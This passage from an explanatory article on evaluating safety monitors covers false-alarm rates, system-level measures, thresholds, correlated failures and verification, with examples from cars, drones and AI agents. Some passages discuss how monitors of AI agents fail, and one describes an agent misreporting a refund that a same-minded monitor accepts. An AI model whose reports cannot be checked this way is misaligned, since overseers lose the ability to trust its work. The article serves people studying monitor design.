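| Share of alarms that are right (precision) | 8.7% | 98.2% |
| False reports missed | 5 | 1,850 |
| Share of unflagged reports that are false | 0.005% | 2.9% |

About 9 percent of the alarms are right in the first setting and about 98 percent in the second, although the monitor is the same. If *p* is the share of reports that are false, the precision is

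0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

When false reports are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Even if the monitor caught every false report in the first setting, only 9 percent of its alarms would be right. To make half of them right, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

The choice of measure can hide this problem. AUROC, the score used for several monitors of AI agents, would be the same in both settings. In their review of the field, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one kind of case is much rarer than the other. That measure does change with the share of false reports, so it is informative only if that share is about the same in the test as in real use.

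Missed detections are harder to count than false alarms because nobody has a reason to inspect a report that the monitor let through. In the first setting, an inspector who picked unflagged reports at random would need to check almost 20,000 to find one false report, so engineers usually insert false reports and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 60 inserted reports, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent, since a monitor with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones.

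Precision and recall do not account for time, so evaluators also need to count false alarms per operating hour (360 in the corridor example, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent) and measure the detection delay. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 false reports but 20 of those alarms come too late for the machine to stop, it protects in only 75 cases.

### What changes once the monitor acts

An alarm affects safety only through the response to it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore proposed three measures of what happens to the whole system, each averaged over the test cases:

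- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the work the system does without the monitor minus the work it does with it.

The first two measures add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If every error is equally harmful, the safety gain divided by the share of wrong outputs equals the monitor's recall. The measures differ from recall when some errors do more harm than others or when the response has effects of its own.

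The researchers tried this in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car was supposed to brake when its object detector placed a person in the danger area ahead. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost too much contrast or an object suddenly appeared in front of the car. They scored the monitor twice on 53 runs, most of which had images disturbed by problems such as smoke, rain or missing pixels.

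| | Scored image by image | Scored by what happened to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

When scored image by image, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detection errors and rarely rejected a good image. But without it, the car would have hit the pedestrian in 15 percent of the runs, and the monitor prevented only half of these accidents. It also cut the share of time the car spent driving by 80 percentage points.

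The two scores differ so much because a single false alarm ended a run. A run had 220 images, so if a monitor's errors were independent, wrongly rejecting only 2 percent of images would almost certainly stop the car. The simulation overstates the disruption from false alarms, since a real car could drive on after one. It also overstates the safety gain, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

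A false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. In the same paper, a drone in an emergency looked for a place to land away from roads and buildings, and a monitor re-examined each candidate at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone switched off its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor caught about 80 percent of the unsafe candidates, but it removed only about a third of the hazard when the researchers compared where the drone would have come down with and without it. Sometimes the monitor rejected a good landing place, and the drone would have come down somewhere more dangerous.

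Later tests do not always measure how a monitor affects the outcome. In 2026, Dario and colleagues applied the same three measures to their runway monitors, but they scored each image separately, so their results don't show how many landings would have ended differently. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that tests on recorded data give more optimistic results than simulations, which revealed safety violations that the recorded data had not. They also note that most studies of these monitors don't examine the response to an alarm.

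### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Another limitation of AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds. A high value means a good threshold exists, but engineers still have to find it, often without examples of the problem they want to catch.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three collections of small images, two types of neural network and four ways of scoring the network's confidence. Each monitor had to reject the images that its network misclassified. The researchers tested it against nine threats, one at a time: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three alterations such as blur, and three kinds of deliberate attack. They set each threshold on four different sets of images:

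- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. In 116 of 864 cases, the resulting monitor rejected every image. Such a monitor can still have a high F1 score. If 80 percent of the images used to set the threshold are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 80 percent, and an F1 score of 0.89.

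The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to balance the numbers of correct and wrong answers before calculating F1. The other was to use the g-mean,

g-mean = √(recall × share of correct answers accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct answers, so its g-mean is zero. Balanced F1 led to fewer missed errors and the g-mean led to fewer false alarms, so the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse.

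Thresholds worked best when the researchers set them using ordinary images and examples of the actual threat. Engineers can do this if they know the threat in advance, but a monitor is often meant to catch threats that nobody foresaw. Examples of other threats were a poor substitute. Without examples of the actual threat, the best choice was to use ordinary images alone with the g-mean. Adding the actual threat to a set that already included the other eight made no significant difference, because its examples were a small part of the mixture.

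Dang and colleagues illustrate the reason with one monitor. The other threats ranged from strange-looking images that caused no error to normal-looking images that caused one. The monitor's scores for these images varied so widely that the best threshold for the mixture was wrong for the threat being tested. The researchers suggest that examples of closely related threats might work better, but they did not test this.

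The study covers only image classification. It compares the methods by rank, so it shows which tended to do better but not how many more errors a poor threshold would let through. Its main warning is that researchers who set a threshold on half of their test data and measure performance on the other half are assuming they already know the threat. A monitor tested this way may do worse in real use.

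A good threshold also cannot make up for a poor score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for monitoring language models as they write, and found that a single threshold on a score from a separate checking program was simple and effective. But the monitor has the same weaknesses as the score, so anything that fools the checking program can also fool the monitor.

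### Faults in the monitor

A monitor is also a program, so it can crash or contain errors, like the unconverted radius in the rule for the drone's person detector. If a machine carries on unless the monitor reports a problem, a crashed monitor leaves it unprotected, and nobody may notice. If the machine needs the monitor's approval for each action, as in certified control, a crash stops it. Requiring approval is safer for machines that can stop safely, but every fault in the monitor then interrupts their work.

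A monitor with correct code can still test for the wrong thing. Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund all orders from "the last month", meaning the previous calendar month. If the agent refunds orders from the last 30 days instead, a monitor built on the same misreading will accept those refunds as correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, describes this failure and points out that it can happen without intent to deceive. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't adopt the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanation.

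The paper also describes a less obvious case, in which the program is correct but its tests cover only part of what it should do. If a later change breaks an untested part, the tests still pass.

Old data can cause a wrong verdict even when the rule is right, as the rover's mistimed sonar readings did. A monitor should treat a measurement that is too old as missing evidence.

### When two failure rates can be multiplied

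Suppose a robot makes one false report in 1,000 and its monitor misses 5 percent of false reports. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected false report in 20,000:

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

This is correct only if the monitor misses 5 percent of the false reports that this robot actually makes. Suppose half of them come from a fault in a camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of these. It then misses 52.5 percent of false reports overall, and one false report in about 1,900 goes undetected. The general rule is

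P(both fail) = P(report false) × P(monitor misses it, given that the report is false).

The last term equals the monitor's average failure rate only when the failures are independent.

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often two programs that rated the severity of network security alerts were wrong about the same alert. The programs used different methods but learned from the same data and the same 30 properties of each alert. On 82,332 test records, the first program was wrong on 19.3 percent and the second on 19.7 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8 percent of the records. Both were wrong on 13.4 percent, about three and a half times as many. When the first program was wrong, the second was also wrong 69 percent of the time.

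Monitors that ask for human help only when two programs disagree miss the errors that occur when both give the same wrong answer. In the study, these made up 57 percent of the combined system's errors. Among the dangerous errors, in which the system rated an alert as less severe than it was, the figure was 91 percent. This was partly because the system chose the more severe rating when the programs disagreed, which prevented most such errors in those cases.

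McDonnell and colleagues also tested a larger version of one program. It was slightly more accurate but disagreed with the other program less often, and the share of dangerous underestimates rose from 1.83 to 2.18 percent. The researchers conclude that disagreement can become a weaker warning as programs improve. The larger version also used fewer properties of each alert, so its size may not be the only cause of these changes.

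Systems that share no parts can still have related failures, because some situations are difficult for all of them. Suppose two obstacle detectors each miss 1 percent of obstacles in clear weather and 19 percent in fog, and half of all obstacles appear in fog. Each misses 10 percent overall, and multiplying those rates gives a 1 percent chance that both miss the same obstacle. But even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of weather, both will miss 0.01 percent of obstacles in clear weather and 3.61 percent in fog, or 1.81 percent on average.

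*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) expresses this as a coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 when failures are independent, above 1 when they tend to coincide, and below 1 when they tend to occur separately. The ratio is 1.81 for the two detectors and 3.53 for the alert programs. If the second detector instead did worse in clear weather, because of glare, and worked well in fog, the ratio would be below 1 and both detectors would miss only 0.19 percent. Engineers can therefore gain more from a monitor that works well where the system is weak than from the one with the best average performance.

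The ratio describes a pair of components, so the same monitor can be independent of one system and closely tied to another. According to the paper, people can lose their independence too. Someone who reads the machine's verdict before the evidence is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

A similar problem arises when a robot uses a learned model of its surroundings both to plan a movement and to judge whether the movement is safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that shared data and internal representations can make both steps fail together. If the model has lost track of a hidden obstacle, the planner may choose a path through it and the safety check may approve that path.

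### A car that stops sending commands

A fail-silent system shuts off its output when it detects a failure, so that it does nothing instead of something wrong. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe such a design for self-driving cars. It has three parts:

1. The commander uses its sensors to plan the car's path.
2. The monitor uses its own sensor data to work out the free space around the car.
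3. A checker sends the path to the steering and brakes only if all of it lies within the monitor's free space. Otherwise it sends nothing, and a backup system takes over.

A missed detection lets an unsafe path through and may cause a collision. A false alarm blocks a safe path, which makes the car less available and can also be dangerous if the car brakes suddenly in traffic.

False alarms are likely in this design even when nothing is broken. The monitor is deliberately simpler than the commander, so it may draw a rougher outline around each obstacle. Suppose the commander plans to pass 0.5 m from a parked car, but the monitor's outline extends 0.7 m from the car's side. The checker then blocks a safe path. Different sensors and slightly different clocks have the same effect, so the diversity that protects against common-cause failure also produces false alarms.

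The proposed solution is for the monitor to send its free space to the commander before the commander plans, so that the commander uses only the area that both classify as free. In the example, the planned path would then pass the parked car at more than 0.7 m, and the checker would accept it. The ride may be less comfortable because the car takes wider detours.

This makes the commander partly dependent on the monitor, but the monitor can only reduce the space the commander treats as free. If a faulty monitor reports a blocked area as free, a working commander still avoids it. If the monitor wrongly reports that everything is blocked, the commander finds no path and the backup system takes over.

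Mehmed and colleagues used a model-checking program to prove that a working commander and a working monitor never cause a false alarm in this design. The proof covers an abstract model, which assumes that the two will always find a path they both accept, that only one part fails at a time, that the parts fail independently and that a faulty checker sends nothing. The study left out missed detections, so the proof doesn't apply if fog hides the same pedestrian from both the commander and the monitor and the monitor accepts the path.

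### When silence is evidence

A monitor's silence is good evidence that a report is true only if the monitor would probably have raised an alarm had the report been false. The monitor in the first table meets this condition, so its silence lowers the chance of a false report from 37 to 2.9 percent. If someone covers its camera and it then stays silent 99 percent of the time whether the report is true or false, its silence leaves the chance at 37 percent, and the person relying on it can't tell from the silence that anything has changed.

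In *Combining Detection and Verification for Secure Vehicular Cooperation Groups*, Asplund (2019) studies cars that coordinate by radio. Each car has a list of nearby vehicles, which can be wrong because it includes a vehicle that isn't there or leaves out one that is. In one example, car A wants to turn onto a main road, but a building blocks its view to the right. Car C is approaching from there and has no working radio. Car B is in a position to see C, but its sensors fail to detect it. The information that reaches A is consistent, so a monitor that looks for contradictions raises no alarm, and A may pull out in front of C.

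Asplund therefore adds a second step after the search for contradictions. A program looks for any arrangement of vehicles that would fit the same data but make the list wrong, given a maximum number of faulty vehicles. There are three possible results:

- **Violation detected:** the data contradict the list.
- **Property verified:** no arrangement that fits the data makes the list wrong.
- **Insufficient data:** the data fit the list, but they also fit an arrangement that makes it wrong.

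In the example, if only B can see that stretch of road and B may be faulty, the result is "insufficient data", and A should wait or edge forward carefully.

Asplund also proves when verification is impossible. To confirm that no vehicle is missing from the list, the reliable vehicles on it must together be able to see every position in the area. Suppose covering the area takes at least three vehicles, the list has four, and up to two may be faulty. As few as two may then be reliable, and a vehicle could be hidden from both. If at most one is faulty, at least three are reliable, which is enough if they are in the right places.

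If up to N listed vehicles may be faulty, confirming one vehicle's claimed position requires at least N other listed vehicles that can see that position. If two may be faulty and only one other can see the position, that vehicle and the one claiming the position could both be giving false information.

Asplund tested the program on artificial traffic scenarios and others based on vehicle movements, and found that it verified correct lists about as well as it detected wrong ones. The proofs assume that messages between working vehicles arrive and that faulty vehicles don't raise false alarms. A verification can also become outdated as the vehicles move, so it needs a timestamp.

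When an AI agent reports that it has issued a refund, the monitor needs evidence that would look different if the customer had not received the money. The agent's own message is not enough, because it could look the same either way. An entry created by the payment system is more reliable, but it would also fit a refund to the wrong customer unless the monitor compares the account number with the order.
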